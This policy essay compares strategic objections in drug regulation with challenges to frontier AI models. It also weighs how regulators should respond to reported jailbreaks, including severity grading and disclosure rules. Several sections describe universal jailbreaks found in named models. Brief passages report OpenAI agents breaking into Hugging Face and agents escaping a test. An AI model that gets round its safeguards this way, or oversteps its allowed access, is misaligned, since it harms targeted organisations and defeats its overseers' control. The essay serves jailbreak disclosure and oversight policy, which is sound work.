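A company can damage a competitor by making the competitor's business more expensive to run, a strategy the economists Salop and Scheffman analysed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Another way is to sell below cost until the competitor gives up, but this is expensive and fails if the competitor can hold out. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, explains that the threat to raise a rival's costs is more credible, that the gains can come quickly, and that the rival doesn't have to leave the market. An early example, from 1968, concerned a mining company that negotiated higher wages. A company can gain from a wage rise that it also pays if its rivals need more workers for the same output.

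Regulation can be a cheap way to raise a rival's costs. The company that files an objection pays for lawyers and experts, while the rival may have to run new tests or wait months to sell anything. Suppose a filing costs $0.5 million and has a 1% chance of delaying a rival by 90 days, and each day of delay is worth $2 million to the filer. The expected gain is:

0.01 × 90 × $2 million = $1.8 million

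The company gains $1.3 million on average after paying for the filing, even though the filing fails 99 times out of 100. It would still break even if the chance of a delay were only 0.28%. Whether the objection is true affects this calculation only if being true makes a delay more likely.

Delaying generic copies of a successful drug could realistically earn its maker two million dollars a day. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites a study that attributed a 1,225-day delay to copies of the sleeping pill Ambien to petitions. Its maker, Sanofi, sold $3.1 billion of the drug in that time, or about $2.5 million a day. Sanofi gained less than that from the delay, because sales aren't profit and it would have kept some customers even with generic competition.

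### Who petitions the FDA, and when

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials but must show that the two drugs are bioequivalent, which roughly means that the body absorbs them at the same rate. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) reports that a brand loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year after a generic goes on sale.

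The FDA created citizen petitions in the 1970s so that ordinary people could ask it to take an action or refrain from one. Brand-name companies use them to ask the FDA to require extra tests on a generic or to dispute the generic's bioequivalence. Since 2007, section 505(q) of the main US drug law has set special rules for petitions aimed at a pending application for a generic or a similar follow-on drug.

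Carrier and Minniti studied every 505(q) petition filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92%. About 39% came within six months of a patent or other exclusive right expiring, and the FDA granted only 2% of those. Bayer filed one petition the day before the patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired, and Teva filed eight to protect its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone.

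*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman et al., 2017) also examined whether companies were systematically using petitions to hold back generics. It found that petitions that could do so had become more common and tended to be filed late.

The 92% denial rate depends on how one counts split decisions. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists the outcomes by year. In fiscal years 2011 to 2015, the agency resolved 105 petitions. It denied 72, granted three and partly granted 26, while petitioners withdrew the other four. The FDA therefore fully denied 69% and granted at least part of 28%. Carrier and Minniti probably counted most of the split decisions as denials. That may be fair, since a partial grant can be trivial, but the 92% figure doesn't mean that the FDA found nothing of value in all the petitions counted as denied.

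A successful petition doesn't necessarily concern safety. The FDA granted two 505(q) citizen petitions in fiscal year 2017, its first full grants since 2013. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Tenth Annual Report to Congress on 505(q) Citizen Petitions*, both probably concerned a company's right to a period without competition.

### How many approvals did petitions delay?

Congress requires the FDA to report each year how many approvals these petitions delayed, and for how long. From fiscal year 2008 to 2015, the FDA counted nine petitions that delayed ten approvals. It counted one more delay in 2016, of 28 days.

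| Fiscal year | 505(q) petitions received | Approvals delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28 | 1 |
| 2016 | 19 | 1 |
| 2017 | 25 | 0 |
| 2019 | 11 | 0 |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |

The FDA corrected the 2017 figure because it had first counted the 2016 delay twice, according to its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*. Petitions delayed none of the 841 generic and other follow-on products that the agency approved in fiscal year 2023, the latest year with a published report.

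A company can profit from filing petitions even if few of them cause delays. The FDA received 194 petitions from 2008 to 2016 (Karst, 2018, *FDA’s Ninth Annual Report to Congress on 505(q) Citizen Petitions*). Ten of them, or about 5%, caused an acknowledged delay, which is five times the chance in the earlier example. Even if every delay lasted only 28 days, a petition whose filer gained $2 million per day of delay would have an expected gain of about $2.9 million.

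The official count may also be too low. Section 505(q) forbids the FDA to delay an approval because of a petition unless the agency decides that public health requires it. If officials simply held an approval until they had answered a petition, the count might miss the delay. Carrier and Minniti found that the FDA approved six generics on the same day it resolved a petition, and another 17 in the same month. The FDA denied all the same-day petitions, and Carrier and Minniti suspect that it had held back approvals until it could deny them.

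But the timing of the approval may instead determine when the FDA answers the petition. The FDA often has to settle the scientific question the petition raises before it can approve the generic, so it may approve the generic and answer the petition together. Karst reports that the agency also maintains it shouldn't rule on one part of an application before the rest. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know when each generic was otherwise ready for approval, and the annual totals don't include those dates.

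### Does a denial show bad faith?

The FDA has to answer these petitions within 150 days, and its review of the generic may take longer. In many such cases, according to Karst, the agency denies the petition without commenting on the substance. Such a denial doesn't show whether the objection was right, let alone whether the company believed it, yet critics often cite the denial rate as evidence that companies file these petitions only to cause delay.

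Even a denial on the merits is weak evidence that a petition was strategic if the FDA usually denies sincere ones too. Suppose half of all petitions are strategic, and the FDA denies 95% of the strategic ones and 85% of the sincere ones. A denial then raises the probability that a petition was strategic from 50% to only 53%.

Late filing is better evidence of intent to delay, especially when a company has had the relevant facts for years, but it can still have an innocent explanation. A brand-name drug company can't object to the tests the FDA will accept from its competitors until it knows what they are, and it may learn that only late in the process.

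A petition that serves its filer's commercial interest can also be correct. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush for snorting or injecting. It then asked the FDA to refuse generic copies of the original on safety grounds. Purdue clearly stood to gain, because its patent on the original was about to expire and newer patents protected the replacement. On 16 April 2013, the day the old patent expired, the FDA agreed that the original's risks outweighed its benefits and said it wouldn't approve copies of it.

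Another drug company, Endo, made a similar request for its reformulated painkiller, Opana ER. The FDA refused the following month because the evidence didn't show that the new version prevented enough abuse. Both companies stood to gain in the same way, so the FDA couldn't have used their motives to tell which was right. Economists have since linked the OxyContin reformulation to a rise in heroin deaths, as some users switched drugs, so its overall effect on safety is disputed. Still, the FDA's OxyContin decision tightened the safety requirement for generics in response to a company that profited from the change.

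### What section 505(q) achieved

Section 505(q) contains four main protections against delay:

- The FDA can't delay an approval because of a petition unless public health requires it, and must explain the issues to the applicant within 30 days of deciding to do so.
- It must answer the petition within 150 days (180 before 2012) and can't extend the deadline, even if the petitioner agrees.
- The petitioner must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the petition includes known unfavourable data, when it learned the key facts and who is paying for the filing.
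- The FDA can deny a petition at any point if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

The FDA mostly met the deadline, missing it for only 14 petitions from 2008 to 2016, according to Karst. Congress's deadline protected generic companies from long waits, but it also made officials give brand-name companies' objections priority over other petitions, including ones about drugs already harming patients. FDA's *Twelfth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* says that the agency met its deadlines partly by taking staff off other work.

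The certification gives the FDA a sworn date to compare with the filing date. It evidently didn't end late petitions, because all the petitions that Carrier and Minniti studied came after the requirement took effect. Carrier later reported in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* that the FDA denied 98% of petitions filed within six months of an expiry date.

As of June 2018, according to Karst, the FDA had never used its power to deny a petition for being a delaying tactic. This isn't surprising, since the agency has to show both that the petition was meant to cause delay and that it raises no valid issue. If a petition raises no valid issue, the agency can deny it in the ordinary way and avoid an argument about motive.

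The FDA tried to deter such petitions with guidance it drafted in October 2018 and finalized in September 2019. The guidance lists signs of a delaying petition, including an unreasonable wait before filing (National Law Review, *FDA 2018 Year in Review*, 2019), a lack of supporting data, and a demand that the generic meet a stricter standard than the petitioner's own drug. If the FDA concludes that a company filed mainly to cause delay, it intends to refer the matter to the FTC and tell Congress.

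The number of petitions resolved fell from 21 in fiscal year 2018 to three in 2023. The FDA thinks the guidance may have contributed, and the timing fits. Companies may also have turned to other tactics, such as moving patients to a slightly different version of a drug before the generic arrives. The FDA didn't identify any petition in 2023 as a delaying tactic, so if the guidance worked, it probably discouraged companies from filing.

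### The FTC's case against Shire ViroPharma

The best-documented allegations of repeated filing concern Vancocin, an antibiotic capsule for a life-threatening gut infection. The FDA had long required clinical trials for generic versions of drugs that act inside the gut. It then indicated that a laboratory test of how the capsule dissolves could be enough. ViroPharma, the maker of Vancocin, opposed the change.

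From 2006 to 2012, the company made 43 submissions to the FDA and the courts, according to the legal database Midpage. The FTC's complaint counted 46, of which 24 were citizen-petition filings. The complaint also described a consultant's "Generic Management Plan" that suggested filing petitions before generic approvals "to slow them down" (Locke Lord, 2018).

In April 2012 the FDA rejected ViroPharma's scientific challenges as unsupported and approved three generic versions of Vancocin the same day. Vancocin sales fell by 70% within three months, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2019). Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019) puts the profits from the delay at hundreds of millions of dollars. ViroPharma filed its original petition before section 505(q) existed, so the new deadline probably didn't apply to that petition.

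ViroPharma may still have had a reasonable objection at the start, because it was defending a standard that the FDA itself had used. Courts never decided whether or when its persistence became abuse. The FTC sued in February 2017, nearly five years after the generics arrived, and by then Shire had bought ViroPharma and sold Vancocin. The FTC relied on a law that lets it sue when a company "is violating" or "is about to violate" the rules. A district court dismissed the case because the petitioning was long over, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. As Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings* (2019) points out, neither court relied on the substance of the allegations.

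The FTC could still challenge past conduct in its own administrative proceedings. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the provision the FTC had used against Shire doesn't allow the agency to recover money. A company that expects to be sued only years later, and to repay nothing, has little reason to stop using filings to delay its rivals.

### When is a petition a sham?

ViroPharma also argued that the law protected its filings. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, people who petition the government have broad immunity from antitrust liability, according to JD Supra. The immunity also applies to companies and covers requests to agencies and courts, but not sham petitioning.

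In 1993, the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for sham lawsuits, which courts have also applied to petitions. A court first asks whether the claim was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could have expected it to succeed. If it was, the court then asks whether the company was using the process itself, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor. A company with a plausible argument therefore keeps its antitrust immunity even if its motive was bad. Some courts look at a long series of filings as a whole, which makes it harder for a company to excuse dozens of weak filings with a single good one.

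In 2008 a jury cleared Sanofi-Aventis in a private lawsuit over a petition about its arthritis drug Arava, even though the FDA had rejected the petition. GlaxoSmithKline failed to get a similar case over its nasal spray Flonase dismissed before trial, and later paid $150 million to settle with one group of buyers. Such lawsuits can make weak petitions expensive, but only years later and in extreme cases.

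The test is deliberately hard to meet, because companies that feared being sued for every failed petition would withhold some true warnings. As a result, the law does little about weak but arguable petitions, the kind a strategic company has most reason to file.

### What changes when objectors get a hearing

People whose interests a nuclear licence could affect can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing before a licensing board, where they can present evidence and experts. Since the NRC tightened its rules in 1989, objectors who want a hearing have had to identify the part of the application they dispute, support the objection with facts or expert opinion, and show that the issue matters to the outcome, so general worries about nuclear power don't qualify.

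A threshold like this saves the regulator from fully investigating unsupported objections, but the objections that pass can cause longer delays. If a hearing in the earlier example delayed the rival for a year instead of 90 days, a 1% chance of delay would be worth $7.3 million instead of $1.8 million. The threshold would discourage a strategic company only if its effect, together with the higher cost of preparing a case, outweighed that fourfold increase.

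The NRC also asks why the objector wants a hearing. In the 1990s Envirocare of Utah, which disposed of waste from uranium processing, sought hearings on applications by two companies that wanted to enter the same business. It argued that the NRC was letting the two companies meet lower standards than Envirocare had met. The NRC refused the hearings because the Atomic Energy Act doesn't protect a company from competition, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1999.

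This rule gives competitors much less opportunity to use hearings strategically, but it also keeps out a company that knows the business well and may be right. Officials could check Envirocare's complaint about unequal standards. The evidence requirement seems a better filter than excluding competitors, since it would have stopped an unsupported complaint from anyone and admitted a well-supported one from Envirocare.

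### What carries over to frontier AI

In AI, as in drugs, a weak filing can be profitable if it costs much less than the delay is worth. Delay may be worth even more in AI because products age quickly. A drug can sell for many years, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks after Fable 5. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 covered about a fifth of that period. The FDA's 150-day deadline would not help a developer in this position, because its model could be out of date before the regulator had to answer.

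However, a company that delays an AI rival has to share the benefit with other competitors. A brand-name drug maker that delays its only generic challenger keeps nearly all the sales the generic would have taken, but customers of a delayed frontier model can choose among several others. If the filer in the earlier example won only a fifth of the diverted business, its expected gain would fall to $0.36 million, less than the $0.5 million cost of filing. Strategic filing therefore makes most sense for the company whose model is the closest substitute for the delayed one.

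Competitors also find it harder to delay a rival that doesn't need permission to sell. A generic drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, so officials can delay it by doing nothing. Neither the EU nor the United States generally requires approval before a company releases a frontier model, so an authority has to act to stop one. The directive on Fable 5 showed that this can happen within a day, but if a regulator ignores a weak filing about an AI model, the model stays on the market.

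Weak filings are harder to recognise in AI than in drugs. The FDA can use established bioequivalence tests to compare a generic with an approved drug that patients have taken for years. Frontier AI has no approved reference model and no agreed limit on risk, so objections that a safeguard is too weak are nearly always arguable, and hardly any would count as objectively baseless under the sham test. A regulator could more easily apply some of the FDA's other warning signs, such as a long wait before reporting a flaw, missing test data, or a demand for a standard that the filer's own model doesn't meet.

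Wrongly dismissing a petition against a generic drug usually exposes patients to limited risk, because doctors already know the main effects of the drug it copies. A new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so wrongly dismissing a warning about one could allow much greater harm. An AI regulator should therefore accept more false alarms than the FDA does, even though each one delays the developer for a larger share of its product's life.

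## Should a release wait while a challenge is checked?

While someone checks a serious but unproven warning about a model, the regulator can leave the model alone, restrict part of it, or stop the release.

### How likely does a fault have to be?

Suppose that stopping a model costs its developer and users $20 million a day, and that a real fault would cause $1 billion of harm a day. A partial restriction, such as blocking one kind of request, removes 80% of the harm for 20% of the cost. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, the expected losses per day, in millions of dollars, are:

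- do nothing: 1,000*p*
- restrict in part: 4 + 200*p*
- stop: 20

A full stop is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 2%. The partial restriction is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.5%, and a full stop is better than the partial restriction only when *p* is above 8%.

| Chance that the fault is real | Do nothing | Restrict in part | Stop | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
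| 0.2% | $2 million | $4.4 million | $20 million | Do nothing |
| 1% | $10 million | $6 million | $20 million | Restrict in part |
| 5% | $50 million | $14 million | $20 million | Restrict in part |
| 20% | $200 million | $44 million | $20 million | Stop |

At 5%, a regulator should stop a model if its only other option is to leave the model alone, but not if it can restrict part of the model instead.

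The right option can change as evidence comes in. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a fault this bad, and filings and replications are as informative as in the earlier example of careful and aggressive rivals. A careful rival's filing raises the probability of the fault to 0.9%, which justifies a partial restriction. One successful replication then raises it to about 15%, which justifies a stop. An aggressive rival's filing raises it to only 0.15%, so the regulator should check the claim without restricting the model. One successful replication then raises it to 2.8%, which is enough for a partial restriction.

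### What the calculation leaves out

Harm can continue after a restriction begins, but the daily figures leave this out. Thieves still have the data they stole, and an attacker who used a jailbreak to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline. When much of the harm is irreversible, a regulator should act at a lower probability than the calculated threshold.

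Restrictions can also do lasting damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident, according to a security specialist quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*.

The estimates are also very uncertain, and few regulators could estimate the harm from a new jailbreak to within a factor of ten. If a real fault would cause $100 million of harm a day instead of $1 billion, every threshold rises tenfold. The partial restriction then beats doing nothing only if the chance of a real fault is above 5%, and a full stop beats the partial restriction only if it is above 80%. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than the order in which the options become the best choice as that chance rises.

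Faults in rival models have the same effect on the thresholds. If attackers could do 90% of the same damage with other models, stopping one model prevents only $100 million of harm a day. An attacker who loses access to a well-guarded model may switch to a poorly guarded one that is capable enough for the attack. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A regulator should therefore test a reported jailbreak on competing models before deciding how much a restriction would achieve.

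Finally, the probability that a filing is right depends on how the regulator responds to filings. In the earlier example of a strategic filing, a day of delay was worth $2 million to a company that paid $0.5 million to file. If every filing triggered even a three-day stop, that company would be guaranteed $6 million. More companies would file weak claims, and the average filing would become less informative. The regulator should therefore check every filing automatically but not automatically impose a restriction.

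### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

Less than two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). They cited security concerns while the administration was building a framework for testing new models. Axios reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

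OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with its flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller ones. The Next Web (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access and that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government about the partners' participation. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the administration had approved them, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. Quartz (2026) reported that the public rollout began on 9 July, after the administration agreed to it.

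A preview for 20 organisations is closer to halting the release entirely than to the partial restriction in the example. It keeps out nearly all attackers and nearly all customers. OpenAI said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to a wide release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. It had a commercial interest in a short preview, but its point about defenders is sound.

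It's hard to tell how much the 13 days improved safety. OpenAI used them to keep testing its safeguards and to check whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work. But a universal jailbreak had got Sol to help with cyberattacks by early August, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, had found no such jailbreak for Sol in July, but its tests combined only publicly documented techniques.

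### Limits on Astra's cyber features

OpenAI restricted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, under its own safety policy. In August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI counts a model's cyber capabilities as "critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

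On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. It said it would release Astra broadly but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for security defenders, once it was confident that the model helped them without adding too much risk. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

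This is much closer to the partial restriction in the example, because most users got the model and lost only the riskiest features. But defenders who lose those features may still lose a lot. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for the previous generation of models. In a test on a set of defenders' requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% and the Daybreak Blue version completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a more select group, completed 95%. TechRadar couldn't verify these figures, and OpenAI probably chose difficult requests for the test, since it recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders.

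A partial restriction may also have been possible for Fable 5. Anthropic can adjust how cautious its classifiers are, and it already blocks many requests it considers low-risk, such as looking for flaws that other tools can find. The government could have asked Anthropic to block all such requests for a few days while someone checked Amazon's report. Defenders would have lost a useful tool, but everyone else could have kept using the model. Amazon's method might still have got past the stricter settings, so the government would have needed to test those settings first.

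### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

To choose between these options, a regulator needs some measure of how much harm a jailbreak could do. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos models. It published an early draft in July, which grades cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on four scores:

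- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a minimum grade, which assessors can raise but not lower.

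In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which includes all four companies, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses four scores very similar to Anthropic's, each from zero to three, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware noted the similarity in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* but couldn't confirm that the Forum's version grew out of Anthropic's. It probably did, given the overlap in membership. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. It also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks, Kumari reports in *Explained*.

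A shared scale would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass provided no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. Officials who thought the bypass enabled a cyberweapon would have had to say what it let attackers do that other tools didn't, and a laboratory could have tested their answer.

But the frameworks don't specify what grade justifies a government restriction or assign the grading to an independent body. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, and want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

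The discoverability score could also reward leaks. In Anthropic's draft, a method scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum if it is public. A competitor could therefore raise the grade by leaking the method. The higher grade would be accurate, because more attackers could then use the method, so a regulator would have to discourage leaks in some other way.

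*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS during the Fable 5 suspension, proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. The proposed scale also distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. The response would escalate with the risk, from a patch to broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users and finally a complete shutdown. CNAS doesn't say how severe a jailbreak must be for each step.

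### Six rules for handling a challenge

A regulator also needs rules for how people submit challenges and how officials handle them. CNAS covers some of the six rules below, as do Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The others are extrapolations from drug regulation, and nobody has tested them on AI.

| Rule | Support in the two AI proposals | Precedent in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible evidence | Implied by CNAS, which wants the government to reproduce each attack | Evidence requirement for nuclear licence hearings |
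| Declared interests | None | Sworn certification in FDA petitions |
| Confidential notice to the developer | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Disclosure of software flaws |
| Neutral replication | Both, with different bodies in charge | Repeat measurements in Gujarat |
| Fixed deadline and written reasons | None | FDA's 150-day limit |
| Penalties for knowingly false submissions | None | Perjury rule for FDA petitions |

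If challengers must provide reproducible evidence, such as the exact prompts and the number of attempts, others can check their claims quickly. The main objection is that some of the worst problems are hard to reproduce. An employee who saw agents escape from a test can't rerun it outside the company. Even a real jailbreak may work only occasionally, and if it succeeds on average once in 50 attempts, a laboratory that tries it 50 times still has a 36% chance of seeing nothing. A regulator should therefore also accept dates, names and internal records that it can check with the developer.

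In a declaration of interests, the filer would tell the regulator whether it sells a competing model, who paid for the work, when it learned the key facts and whether it ran the same test on its own model. This would help officials decide how sceptical to be before anyone has replicated the result, but it could also lead them to dismiss a true warning because of who sent it. Declared interests can also be hard to interpret. Amazon would have had to declare that it both competed with Anthropic and owned part of it, and officials couldn't have worked out from this whether it was more likely to exaggerate the flaw or play it down. It would have been more useful for them to know whether Amazon had run the same test on its own model.

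Confidential notice lets the developer fix the flaw or explain why the report is wrong before attackers learn the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then allow limited time for a fix before publication. They model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

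The regulator needs to hear of a flaw at the same time as the developer, because a developer told privately might block only the reported prompts, work out which employee complained, or do nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he got only an automated reply.

Requiring neutral replication does more than any other rule to separate true reports from false ones, whatever the filer's motive. The hardest part is finding a neutral body with enough expertise. CNAS's choice of the NSA is questionable because the agency had reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would be independent of any single company, but frontier developers would help write its grading standard and pay its bounties. Using two laboratories with different funders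 would help, but would take up more of the few available experts.

A deadline limits how much a weak challenge can cost a developer. With the illustrative figures, an unjustified 18-day stop costs $360 million, compared with $12 million for an unjustified three-day partial restriction. Written reasons let the developer and outside experts look for mistakes. In its June statement on the suspension, Anthropic called for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", but didn't propose a time limit.

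However, a difficult test may take longer than the deadline allows. Officials who must decide too early might lift a justified restriction, or extend every restriction because they fear blame for an attack. One solution is to let a restriction lapse after a few days unless the regulator explains in writing what it has confirmed, what it still needs to test and how long that will take. The regulator could leave the details of the attack out of the public version.

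Penalties for knowingly false submissions should discourage companies from inventing evidence. Their main weakness is that the regulator has to prove the company knew its submission was false. If a false filing earns a company $5.5 million after costs, and the regulator can prove the lie in one case out of 20, the fine would have to exceed $110 million to make lying unprofitable. Penalties also don't deter a company from reporting a real but trivial flaw as an emergency, which is probably the more common tactic. This rule is therefore the least useful of the six, though it would be easy to include.

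### Who would the rules deter?

Any requirement that makes filing a challenge more expensive deters people with little to gain before it deters strategic competitors. Suppose that meeting all the requirements costs $100,000 in testing and legal advice. A company that earns $2 million from each day of a rival's delay recovers that after just over an hour of delay. A two-person research group may not have the money, and it earns nothing from the delay.

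Small groups already face other obstacles. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers who test for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use, and the legal protections for ordinary security research may not clearly cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but only from researchers they accept. Those researchers must sign agreements not to publish findings without consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

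Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of risk. Researchers at several American universities have also released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

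A regulator can lower the barrier for small groups by making it easier to report a problem than to request a restriction. Anyone could send a short report with whatever evidence they have, and officials would check the most serious reports first. A company that wants a competitor's model restricted would have to supply full test records, declare its interests and accept liability for false statements. Officials could still restrict a model based on a small group's report if a neutral laboratory confirmed it, or if the likely harm was too great to wait.

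A competitor could try to avoid the stricter requirements by paying a small group to file a challenge on its behalf, so even the short report should state who funded the work. Disclosing this takes an honest researcher almost no effort.

Employees need different treatment because they may have the best evidence and the most to lose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would verify the identity of everyone who submits a report, which makes sense for people who handle dangerous prompts but could deter someone from reporting their own employer. A regulator could accept anonymous tips from employees and use its own powers to get the records they describe. Some tips would be malicious or mistaken, but checking a specific log entry is far less disruptive than stopping a model.
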